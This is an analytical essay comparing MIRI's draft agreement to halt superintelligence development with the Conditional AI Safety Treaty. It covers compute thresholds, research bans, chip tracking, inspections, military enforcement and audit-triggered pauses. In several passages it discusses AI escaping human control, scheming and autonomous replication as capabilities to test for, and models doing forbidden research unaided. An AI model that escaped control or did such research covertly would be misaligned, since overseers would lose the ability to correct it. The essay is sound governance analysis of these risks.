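MIRI relies on rough comparisons, although companies use scaling laws to predict the results of large training runs from small ones. These laws predict how well a model will guess the next piece of text, but someone must still work out what a given score means for an ability such as AI research. The predictions also depend on algorithms and data staying the same. MIRI thinks predictions might become reliable if a halt actually froze both, but negotiators must choose a number before the halt begins.

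MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. This is a good argument for not going beyond today's models, but it doesn't explain why the cap should be below them. MIRI sets it below the frontier because the agreement would take time to negotiate. It imagined a delay of one to two years and cited an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. After two years, a 10^24 FLOP run would match one of 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the time of writing, three times the size of DeepSeek-V3's. The cap would then already permit models better than the ones it was based on. The delay could matter much more, since an analysis MIRI published in December 2025 suggests that the computation needed to match existing models might fall 60-fold a year.

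A higher limit would be easier to inspect, since a training run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips. MIRI considered this but gave it little weight. It also says it does not oppose every improvement on current AI, and hopes that the danger begins somewhere above the best existing models. Because it doesn't know how far above them the danger begins, it recommends staying below the level of those models.

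MIRI calls the thresholds a gamble. It is betting that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement begins, and that illegal research afterwards would not make 10^22 FLOP enough. But the stated aim is to prevent automated researchers, which would probably take less compute to train than a superintelligence. The limits are therefore more likely to fail at preventing automated researchers, and that failure might be enough to make superintelligence possible within the limits too.

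Under the draft, the head of the Technical Body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. This is far quicker than the annual review in the 2023 treaty, but either the United States or China could veto a stricter limit when the 30 days end. Either country could also use its veto to block attempts to relax the limits.

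### What 16 chips can do in two years

The draft would gather most AI chips into monitored data centres but let people keep clusters equivalent to up to 16 H100s elsewhere. A cluster at that limit cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares it to one at a well-funded university lab. The training limits and the chip limit have to be set in relation to each other, because inspectors would not monitor these clusters.

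Scher and colleagues calculate how far one could get. An H100 can perform about 0.99 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second, or 1.98 × 10^15 with 8-bit numbers. They assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, which they consider realistic but optimistic. The speed of the whole cluster is then

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

Dividing 10^22 by this speed gives about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, to reach the Monitored Threshold. The Strict Threshold takes a hundred times as long, or two years. On the same assumptions, other clusters would need:

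| H100 chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours |

A hobbyist is unlikely to cross the Monitored Threshold by accident. Crossing the Strict Threshold in secret on 16 chips would take a single training run of two years. MIRI says a run that long would be unprecedented and might attract notice, but admits that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters of this size.

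The calculation protects the Strict Threshold better than the Monitored Threshold. In a year, 16 H100s would perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, 50 times the amount that requires permission. For small clusters, the approval rule therefore relies largely on voluntary compliance. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could be used to break the ban in an afternoon, so inspectors there would have to know at all times what the chips were doing.

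### Approval by American and Chinese inspectors

Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer's government must give the Technical Body the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the total computation. Inspectors representing the United States and China must then be present at the facility and approve the run in writing. Either side can refuse or demand changes. The inspectors may not take data or storage devices away. During the run, the Technical Body can ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model. If it finds worrying abilities or behaviour, it can order a pause of that run or a whole class of runs.

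Inspectors also compare the code with a whitelist of permitted techniques. MIRI expects the whitelist to include algorithms from before the agreement and exclude later ones, because the draft separately bans research into better training methods. The whitelist restricts the results of automated research because it applies whether a person or an AI discovered a method. If a company's AI found a way to train models with a tenth of the computation, the company could not legally use that method in any run above 10^22 FLOP.

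The whitelist covers only methods that change a model's parameters, so better prompting falls outside it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better on a critical test. They propose that the Technical Body track such gains.

An earlier version, *Article IV* in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, was more lenient. It has the same three thresholds but no whitelist. Approval is automatic if the international agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend that period. Under *Article IV*, other countries do not receive the details of lawful runs, whereas the November draft shares information about every declared run with the United States and China.

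Requiring both countries to approve a training run makes an overworked agency less likely to let a dangerous one through, but it also lets either country block the other's harmless projects. Article IV sets no deadline for an answer and drops the earlier version's right to appeal delays. A developer's government could still use the agreement's general dispute procedure, but the same two countries would decide the outcome. American and Chinese companies would also have to show their code to inspectors from the other country, which governments might find harder to accept than the cap itself.

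The draft allows exceptions, called carve-outs, for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses that the head of the Technical Body considers safe. A carve-out may permit a supervised run above 10^24 FLOP or make approval the default for a smaller one. The earlier version required a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council to grant a carve-out. In the November draft, the Technical Body can grant one unless a council member vetoes it. Carve-outs would allow some harmless large models that a cap without exceptions would prohibit.

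### Why old models may run but not be heavily retrained

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were already above the Strict Threshold. According to MIRI, about 30 were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the first of which was OpenAI's GPT-4. MIRI's draft does not make anyone delete a model, although the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, one of its precedents for a limit below existing levels, made the naval powers scrap dozens of warships. Developers have publicly released the weights of many models above the threshold, and no government could find and erase all the copies.

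Governments could still prevent large modifications, because those take many chips. The draft therefore counts any further training of an older model as post-training and limits it to 10^23 FLOP. Without this stricter limit, a developer could take a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and add almost 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The result could be far more capable than anything the agreement lets people train from scratch.

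Old models could still help with forbidden work in other ways, such as by writing training examples for a new, smaller model. The definition of a training run doesn't clearly include the computation used to write these examples. The whitelist governs data generation, so inspectors could object, but only to runs above 10^22 FLOP.

More importantly, an old model can do AI research. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, they thought it was not obvious that existing models could advance superintelligence much just by running. But the permission covers whatever models exist when the agreement takes effect. An agreement signed now would let companies keep running models such as Claude, which already writes most of Anthropic's code, and each year of delay would add more capable ones.

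### "Why not wait and pause later?"

MIRI believes that the models of 2025 were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, so a halt then would have given up useful technology to prevent something that had not happened. MIRI accepts that its agreement would sacrifice beneficial AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and end the American lead. A government could reasonably prefer to prepare the inspections now and stop training only when tests show a serious danger.

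Scher and colleagues reply that no one can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, so a government that waits for clear evidence may go past the point where it needed to stop. This supports a cautious limit but not any particular one, since the same uncertainty would justify a limit of 10^23 FLOP. They say that their numbers are only guesses.

Their argument about what happens after a late stop is more persuasive. Governments would then have to supervise how people run AI as well as how they train it, because an existing model could keep finding ways around the cap. The authors think it is much easier to tell whether someone is creating a new model than whether an existing one is doing forbidden research among millions of ordinary tasks. They also expect waiting to spread more chips around the world and give governments time to build secret data centres, which the authors thought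 probably did not exist yet.

MIRI believed its draft agreement would work technically if countries adopted it at once, but warned that progress in AI could weaken it. If today's models are close to automating research, the draft needs the controls on running AI that an early halt was supposed to make unnecessary. The draft's possible route to adoption, presented as a hypothetical scenario, is also slow. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations, then notify each other of large training runs, and only then negotiate a ban. The pause would therefore come later, after companies had trained larger models.

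Others hope for a short pause in which AI systems would do the research needed to make stronger AI safe. Scher and colleagues say this might work if companies were far more careful than they are now, but consider it an irresponsible gamble. Early systems may not be capable enough to solve the problem, and building more capable ones would increase the danger. People would also have to trust these systems, or get useful work out of them without trusting them. Scher and colleagues therefore want an agreement that could last for decades, even if governments later decide they can lift it sooner.

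Some advocates of a halt are now proposing to slow AI research first, to gain time to arrange the halt. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest moving computing power away from research that makes AI more capable, starting in January 2027. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on such research would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They do not expect this to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up a more durable regime. MIRI's agreement is one of their two candidates for that regime.

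## MIRI's draft agreement: research ban, chip monitoring and enforcement

A cap on training stops working if training methods improve much after governments set it. The draft therefore also bans research into better methods, which are much harder to police than large data centres. Most of its remaining articles cover how governments would find chips, monitor their use and act against anyone who cheats.

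### Why the draft bans research as well as large training runs

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They think it is necessary because continued research could defeat the cap in three ways.

The most predictable problem is steady progress in algorithms. If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, so does the size of the cluster that inspectors have to watch. To keep the unmonitored allowance of 16 H100-equivalents from permitting more capable AI, the coalition would have to cut it to about five chips after one year and to one chip after two and a half. At the 60-fold yearly rate that MIRI suggested in December 2025, the allowance would fall to one chip in about eight months. Eventually, home computers would become powerful enough to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor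 them and think it would be wrong to try.

Progress can also come in jumps. The paper cites an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, which is about two years of ordinary progress. A regulator who watches a steady trend can see trouble coming, but might get almost no warning of a jump like this.

The last worry is that a different approach to AI might succeed, such as systems modelled on detailed maps of the brain or the older method of writing out rules by hand. These would probably need far less computation than current methods, so a limit on FLOP would hardly affect them. Scher and colleagues also note that people learn from much less data than current AI does, which suggests that far more efficient methods are possible.

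### What Article VIII restricts

Article VIII lists four kinds of Restricted Research:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its abilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computation needed;
- methods for spreading training over many sites, or for getting around the compute thresholds;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

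The Technical Body's Research Controls division would sort this research into two classes. Controlled Research may continue, but governments must monitor it and let the division review it. Banned Research must stop, and nobody may fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it, or supply it with chips. The list is meant to cover projects split between countries, such as a company in one country whose employee in a second operates chips in a third.

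Research on particular applications remains legal if it does not advance general cognitive abilities. The draft names medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks.

Article VIII applies equally to research by people and research by AI. Each government must prevent Banned Research by "any entity within its jurisdiction", so a company would break the rule whether it had its staff or its AI agents look for a better training method. It could still legally use the same agents to search for new drugs. A Narrow Path takes nearly the opposite approach, letting people continue to improve AI but limiting how much AI may help them.

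The wording may be too weak to stop the steady progress that the authors worry about. Twelve monthly improvements of 10% multiply to a roughly threefold gain over a year, yet a researcher could defend each one as neither significant nor dramatic. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues say the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train, including better algorithms for inference, but the article itself does not go that far.

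An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, restricts any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models that would make them more capable or more efficient, as well as all research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning. These restrictions leave fewer gaps but would put a great deal of harmless computer science under government review. The November draft leaves the Research Controls division to draw the line and gives no example of research that would be Controlled rather than Banned.

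Governments have restricted research before. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person works for a private company. The courts have never settled whether this is compatible with the constitutional right to free speech. Their best chance came in 1979, when the government tried to stop a magazine from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb but then dropped the case. Scientists have also restricted themselves. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed not to carry out some dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

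These precedents show that such rules are possible, but AI is a harder case. Nuclear weapons research began as a secret government project, whereas companies and universities around the world already know how to train AI models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that governments start by restricting funding and publication. They expect most researchers to stop once the work is illegal, because most want to keep a respectable job.

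### Keeping track of the researchers

Article IX requires each country to have an agency that knows the researchers working close to the forbidden areas, explains the rules to them and punishes violations. The agency must also provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries, since someone working on a legal application could stumble on a better general training method.

To check that countries were complying with the research ban, American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research, with someone from the researcher's own government present. They could also monitor where these people work, and place auditors inside organisations whose projects are hard to tell apart from forbidden ones. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* provided for monitoring the researchers' whereabouts as well as their jobs.

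Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because they estimate that only a few hundred researchers are critical. They added up the contributors listed for six leading models, including 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, and got 2,708. Some companies, such as Anthropic and xAI, publish too little to count, so they raised their estimate to about 5,000 researchers at top AI companies. By comparison, about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and at least several million have some technical knowledge of AI.

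The International Science and Technology Center is a precedent for helping AI researchers who lose their jobs. From 1994, it helped keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. Paying a few thousand AI researchers to do other work would cost little compared with what companies now spend on data centres.

However, counting researchers is useful only as long as people do the research. A small team with a strong existing model and enough chips might now do work that used to take hundreds of specialists, and inspectors could not detect this from the team's employment records. Interviews and auditors would still help, because somebody has to start the project and pay for it. But as AI takes over more of the work, inspectors would learn less from monitoring people and have to rely more on monitoring chips.

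*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a later MIRI paper, lists 28 possible ways to check compliance, including search warrants, whistleblowers and reviews of training code. Some are not ready for use, and others might prove undesirable. The paper deliberately leaves open which research governments should prohibit, so the boundary in Article VIII remains vague.

### Finding the chips and watching their use

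Article V applies to any set of AI chips with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents if they are in one place, work together or share connections faster than 25 gigabits per second. The speed threshold is meant to stop people from splitting a cluster between buildings. Within 120 days, each country must find all such clusters, put them in declared facilities and give the Technical Body a register of them, which it updates every 90 days. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and approval. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

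The agreement would not require governments to take ownership of the chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, under supervision. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored facility and use them remotely, much as cloud customers already do.

An appendix sets out a timetable that starts with the largest clusters. Authorities would be monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the rest could take two years, although Article V allows only 120 days. Honest owners would have reported their clusters early, so those found late would mostly be ones that somebody had hidden.

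The methods for finding secret chip clusters depend on the cluster's size. One H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so a cluster of 10,000 needs at least 7 megawatts, and satellites can often detect its power lines and waste heat. Inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has turned it into a secret data centre. To find smaller clusters, the authorities would use sales records, interviews with the technicians who install cooling systems, and sting operations against smugglers.

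Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would be enough for 100 hidden clusters of 1,000 chips, each able to reach the Strict Threshold in 12 days. Chinese police could probably find many of these clusters if they wanted to. Other countries would find it harder to be sure that a government isn't hiding chips itself, and the draft relies on their intelligence services to check.

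New chips are easier to track, because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. Article VI places inspectors along this supply chain and halts production wherever they cannot monitor it. Members could normally sell chips to each other, but selling chipmaking equipment would require the Executive Council's consent. Chips are out of date within a few years, but a country that acquired a factory and then left the agreement could keep making new ones for much longer. The council could also cap yearly production to keep countries from stockpiling chips.

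Finally, inspectors must know what the chips are doing. Article VII allows on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared work to check that the operator described it truthfully. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than inference does, so inspectors could fit slow cables that let a data centre run existing models but not train new ones. If inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the operator must switch the chips off. Monitoring devices built into the chips might eventually replace the inspectors, but secure ones could take two to five years to develop. None of these measures shows whether a running model is doing forbidden research, which is harder to detect.

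Military and intelligence data centres could get lighter treatment, with more automated checks and less access for foreigners. Governments would be unlikely to sign without this concession. But a government that wanted to cheat would probably do so at one of these sites, and Scher and colleagues offer no detailed method for checking them without exposing their secrets.

### A council of two, each with a veto

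The Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, acts by consensus, and either country can veto decisions of the Technical Body. The head of the Technical Body can use the emergency power to change the permitted cluster size and the boundaries of Restricted Research for 30 days, as well as the training thresholds. If someone discovered a training method that needed much less compute, the head could restrict further work on it at once, but either government could let the restriction lapse after 30 days.

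Members outside the council have little say. They may join its debates if invited and can suggest amendments, but amendments take effect for all members once the two governments on the council agree. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as quick and as a fair reflection of who has power over AI. They expect that other important countries might negotiate their way onto the council.

Any member may also ask the council for a "challenge inspection" of a suspected secret site. If the council approves, the host country must admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. A country can face at most 20 inspections a year. The inspections are weakest against the United States and China, the two countries most able to build superintelligence. Since approval takes consensus, either could block an inspection on its own territory,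 and the same rule would let it block a finding that it had broken the agreement.

To compensate, the draft relies on the two governments to spy on each other. The Technical Body must give both of them everything it learns, and members promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote sensors. Article X also protects whistleblowers by cancelling any confidentiality agreement that would silence them and obliging members to offer them and their families asylum. These protections could be valuable because even a well-hidden project needs many staff, and some of them may fear what they are building.

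*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has a more traditional structure, with an International Superintelligence Agency that does the verification itself. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk from that August, also proposed an international body to monitor AI and enforce the bans. In the draft treaty, a council of 15 countries oversees the agency. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and a conference of all the treaty's members elects the other ten. Appointing or dismissing the agency's head takes a two-thirds vote, but a simple majority can order a challenge inspection, so other countries could send inspectors to an American or Chinese site over that government's objection. That would make cheating riskier, but it would also give both governments a reason not to sign, and an agreement that lacked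 either one would achieve very little.

### From sanctions to military strikes

A member that suspects another country of a violation must first ask it for an explanation. That country has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If that fails, the council can demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

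Article XII allows actions such as cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres when there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to, in violation of the agreement. The actions must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies a country must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker must publicly explain what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not use the action to seize territory or change a government. The council reviews the action afterwards and does not have to approve it in advance.

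Article II presumes that anyone who trains a model above the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so in principle one illegal training run could justify an attack if nothing milder would work. The presumption does not cover research. A country that suspected a rival of using AI agents to find better algorithms, without training a large model, would need separate evidence that the rival was trying to build superintelligence.

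Treaties usually don't state the threat of force, but Scher and colleagues do so openly because they think a clear threat deters better and because it lets them write down limits on the use of force. They cite as precedents Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, the American bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. Under the draft, members agree not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or to retaliate for it. It is hard to imagine China or the United States keeping that promise after the other had bombed one of its data centres, so Article XII is more credible as a threat against smaller countries.

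A country may leave on 12 months' notice. During that year it must hand over or disable all its covered clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and after leaving it can still face Protective Actions. A government that left in order to build superintelligence would have strong reason to refuse to give these up. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem and cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions. They mention stronger options, such as installing switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, or placing important data centres in third countries.

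Destroying the chips and the factories would be more drastic, and a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues decided against this because people could no longer use existing AI. They assume that good monitoring and a willingness to act would leave enough time to stop a country that broke out of the agreement, even though a large data centre could exceed the Strict Threshold within hours.

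### The path from declarations to superintelligence

The full agreement takes effect in the fourth stage of a hypothetical six-stage sequence. In Stage One, the American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration on AI and promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. The two countries also begin to track chips and fund research into verification. Stage Two adds secure lines between officials, yearly confidential reports on the most important AI systems and advance notice of large training runs. In Stage Three, the two countries negotiate the limits and test ways of checking how chips are used.

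The last two stages concern the end of the halt. In Stage Five, the world works on making superintelligence safe and on related problems such as unemployment and concentrated power. In Stage Six, it builds superintelligence. Possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include years of successful safety research and broad agreement that its methods work. The agreement's articles contain none of these conditions, so the Executive Council would decide when to lift the restrictions, and either country could prolong the halt indefinitely.

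Arms control has often developed gradually like this, and the early stages would be useful even if the later ones never happened. But the first two stages don't restrict training or research, and the authors give no dates. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* recommends against starting with steps that let AI research continue, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand.

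### Would the agreement help authoritarian governments?

The draft would give governments a register of AI chips, inspectors in data centres and files on thousands of scientists. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might give one to ten people unrivalled power. They also point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research. As safeguards, they propose narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries, among other measures.

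The reply is strongest for people who think companies might succeed in controlling a superintelligence. MIRI expects one built with current methods to escape everyone's control, in which case it would not make anyone a dictator. People who doubt that superintelligence is coming soon would see only new surveillance powers. The suggested safeguards would also do little in a country where courts and journalists cannot challenge the government.

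Restricting research could also slow the safety research needed to end the halt. Many techniques for making AI safer are also training methods, and some make models more useful and capable. The draft permits exceptions for safety evaluations, and the Controlled category could allow more. Scher and colleagues hope for "negligible collateral damage" outside AI but concede that the ban may have to be fairly broad within AI, where most safety research takes place.

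### Countries that stay outside

An agreement between only some countries might just let others take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

MIRI answers this objection in a separate post. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters, and poorer ones would get technical help and have some of their costs paid by richer members. Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips or the machines to make them, and the chips they already had would wear out. Members could also refuse to import AI services from those countries. Researchers who moved abroad to continue forbidden work would risk arrest, while those who stayed could take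 funded jobs in safer fields.

These measures would work against a country that needs large numbers of chips. MIRI concedes that better algorithms could eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in computing power, though it thinks this would take a country with few chips many years. That estimate may be too long if AI systems do the research. A country outside the agreement could download existing models, run them on its own chips, and have them look for training methods that need less computing power, and a shortage of chips would slow this work but not prevent it.

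MIRI wants at least as much participation as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 members. Even with that treaty, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea obtained nuclear weapons. The world has survived those four failures, but by MIRI's account it might not survive a single failure to prevent superintelligence, so the draft needs Article XII as well as the trade restrictions.

### A slow build-up as an alternative to a halt

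Some people who share MIRI's fears would rather slow AI down than stop it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on an essay, published that July, that recommends a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China. Companies in several countries would continue towards superintelligence, but over perhaps a decade instead of a year.

One argument for a slow build-up is that researchers learn more about controlling powerful AI by studying models somewhat stronger than today's, and could use those models as assistants. Another is that a halt lasting decades might not hold, because governments change. If the agreement collapsed after 20 years, the race would resume with little safety research to show for the delay. With a slow build-up, researchers would make some progress on safety each year, so less time would be wasted if the agreement collapsed.

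Scher and colleagues distrust plans to have AI do the safety research, but they accept that a pause of about five years might substantially reduce the danger. They want to prepare for a longer pause in case five years is too short. This is a reasonable way to decide how long to plan for, but it doesn't address the worry that the coalition might collapse first.

Both courses would require the United States and China to track chips and check each other's data centres, so governments could start that work before choosing between them. They would have to choose once AI systems could do most AI research, because a slow build-up would let companies use such systems for supervised research on stronger models, while Article VIII would forbid it. The choice depends largely on whether people could supervise that research well enough to notice when it went wrong. If so, the ban would remove the most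 useful source of help with safety. Otherwise, a slower schedule would give people more time to look for mistakes but no reliable way to find them.

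## The Conditional AI Safety Treaty: a halt that safety institutes can trigger

Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, countries would agree now to a halt that begins only if AI becomes too dangerous. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, first proposed it in *Time* magazine in 2024. The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would promise to stop any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI safety institutes judged that AI had come too close to escaping human control. In March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues turned the idea into a short list of provisions, which leaves many of the hardest details to the institutes. The provisions would ideally cover military models as well as civilian ones.

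### If-then commitments between states

The treaty applies the if-then commitment, an idea AI companies had already adopted, to states. A 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay releasing or even developing the model until they are. In the primer's main example, the capability, or "tripwire", is advising a malicious user well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The safeguards must prevent determined users from getting this advice from the model and make it very unlikely that terrorists could steal its weights. A developer that can't provide both safeguards shouldn't even store the model.

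People who disagree about whether or when AI will reach a given capability can accept the same commitment. Those who expect the capability next year expect the safeguards then too, while those who think it will never arrive expect to pay for little more than some tests. Developers can also estimate when their models will reach the tripwire and hire security staff in time.

The treaty makes both halves of the if-then commitment vaguer. Its "if" is a judgement that a model's risk is unacceptable, and its "then" is a pause, with no list of safeguards that would end it. A general judgement can cover dangers that nobody foresaw, but it leaves testers without specific abilities to look for and gives governments that distrust each other more to argue about.

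### Thresholds in earlier treaty proposals

Like most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, theirs starts oversight at a threshold of training compute. The thresholds in earlier proposals differ by a factor of up to 10,000. Miotti and Wasil's 2023 treaty sets it at 10^21 FLOP, a draft by Tolga Bilge at 10^23, a certification scheme by Robert Trager and colleagues at 10^24, and PauseAI's proposal at 10^25. All but PauseAI's are below the threshold for the EU's duties on the largest models.

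Some proposals also let only a joint international laboratory develop AI above a certain limit. Under Bilge's draft, only the laboratory could train models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could go above 2.5 × 10^25. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues base their limits on risk instead. A joint laboratory would take over development above a "tolerable" level of risk, and development would stop above an "unacceptable" level until adequate controls existed. This requirement to stop comes closest to the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which has no joint laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues reject any exemption for an international research institute, so their pause would apply to everyone.

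The Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposal uses a compute threshold only as a first filter, calls such thresholds "a necessary if imperfect regulatory tool" and doesn't propose a number. The safety institutes would set the threshold, decide which computation counts towards it and revise it as algorithms improve. The researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months, while the 2023 treaty has a yearly review.

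Leaving the threshold unspecified does less harm here than it would in MIRI's draft, because crossing it leads to an inspection, not a ban. If the institutes set it too low, they audit some harmless models. Setting it too high is the more serious mistake, since nobody would have to test a small model that was unusually good at AI research.

The review also covers a dispute about whether any treaty is realistic. Some researchers expect rivalry and slow ratification to defeat a treaty, and would rather build on existing bodies through non-binding declarations and standards. Others favour a framework convention like the UN's on climate change, in which countries agree on broad aims and negotiate specific duties later. Scholefield and colleagues choose a treaty because the risks are severe and cross borders.

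### Three audits and a pause

Developers of models above the threshold would face audits of their models, security and governance. In the model audit, institutes or other public bodies would measure what the model can do and try to make it misbehave. They would repeat these tests during development, at intervals the institutes approve, and would have more access than a customer has. With the fullest access, they could examine the model's weights and internal activity and retrain it themselves, which may bring out abilities that ordinary prompts don't.

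Accredited private firms could carry out the other two audits. Security auditors would check how well the developer protects its weights, code and data, since a thief could remove a model's safety filters or train it further. Governance auditors would look at how the company assesses risks and prepares for emergencies, and whether its staff take safety seriously. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar at nuclear sites by reading documents and interviewing employees. Governments could introduce both audits fairly soon, because other dangerous industries already have them. Model testing, which the pause mainly depends on, is still immature.

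The rule for pausing is ambiguous. Scholefield and colleagues write that institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, whether from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use. They also write that states should pause its development if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable. With today's tests, an institute might often be unable to reach either conclusion.

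Institutes could also demand a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below a set level. Scholefield and colleagues give the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal that new reactors have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. In 2024, the Observatory suggested a stricter limit of 0.002% a year for loss of control. No developer could show from experience that it met either limit. Even 30,000 accident-free years of operation would give only about 95% confidence that the yearly risk was below 1 in 10,000. Reactor engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, and AI researchers have nothing comparable for a language model.

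If developers had to prove safety to that standard, no leading model would pass, and the treaty would in practice halt all training above the threshold. If the institutes had to prove danger, training of a dangerous model could continue because the tests had missed the danger. The treaty could therefore be almost as strict as a moratorium or not much stricter than current practice.

### Checking compliance and rewarding members

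Cloud providers would verify their customers' identities and report how much compute they use. States would trace chips through customs and financial records, use satellites to look for data centres, and inspect suspicious sites. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial intelligence the most feasible verification methods, and devices built into chips the least feasible. They suggest that an international body could carry out the inspections to reduce suspicion between states.

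These methods could reveal a large undeclared training run. They would be less useful for checking whether another country's institute had tested a model honestly, or whether a company had obeyed an order to stop, since the company's data centre could still be busy with lawful work.

The provisions include no rewards for joining, although Scholefield and colleagues think a treaty may need some. The ideas they find most promising are sharing AI's benefits with countries that aren't at the forefront and using trade as an incentive. Under Trager and colleagues' trade scheme, for example, certified countries must restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. Both ideas would mainly attract countries that buy AI from others. The United States and China build their own, so each country's main reason to join would be the other's promise to stop.

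### Automated research is not a named trigger

The provisions do not list automated AI research or self-improvement as a reason to pause. The closest phrase in the paper is "AI development", which appears in two lists of capabilities that Scholefield and colleagues take from other researchers. One, from the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, covers abilities associated with loss of control, including scheming and autonomous replication. The other covers dangerous capabilities that testers might look for. An institute could therefore pause a model for its research ability only if it decided that this ability made loss of control, or one of the other risks, unacceptably likely.

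Many institutes might decide that, but a company could object that its model had never disobeyed anyone and did all its research under supervision. A named tripwire would avoid much of this argument. For example, testers could give a model a fixed amount of compute and a month to improve the training of a small language model, then compare its result with an experienced human team's. The Carnegie Endowment primer recommends a safety buffer, which here could mean starting the pause when the model achieved half the team's improvement. This test would also be far easier to run than a realistic test of whether a model can help make weapons, because nobody would have to make anything lethal.

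### What would happen to a model that could do AI research unaided

Suppose an American company is training a model above the threshold. Partway through, testers give the model some chips, and without human help it plans and runs experiments and finds a better training method.

The American institute would probably test American models, because institutes from other countries may not get the deep access and security clearance they need. Those institutes would then have to accept its results. But allies can share the work, as the British and American institutes did when they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chinese testers would be much less likely to get the same access, so China might have to rely on the United States' account of how dangerous a model was.

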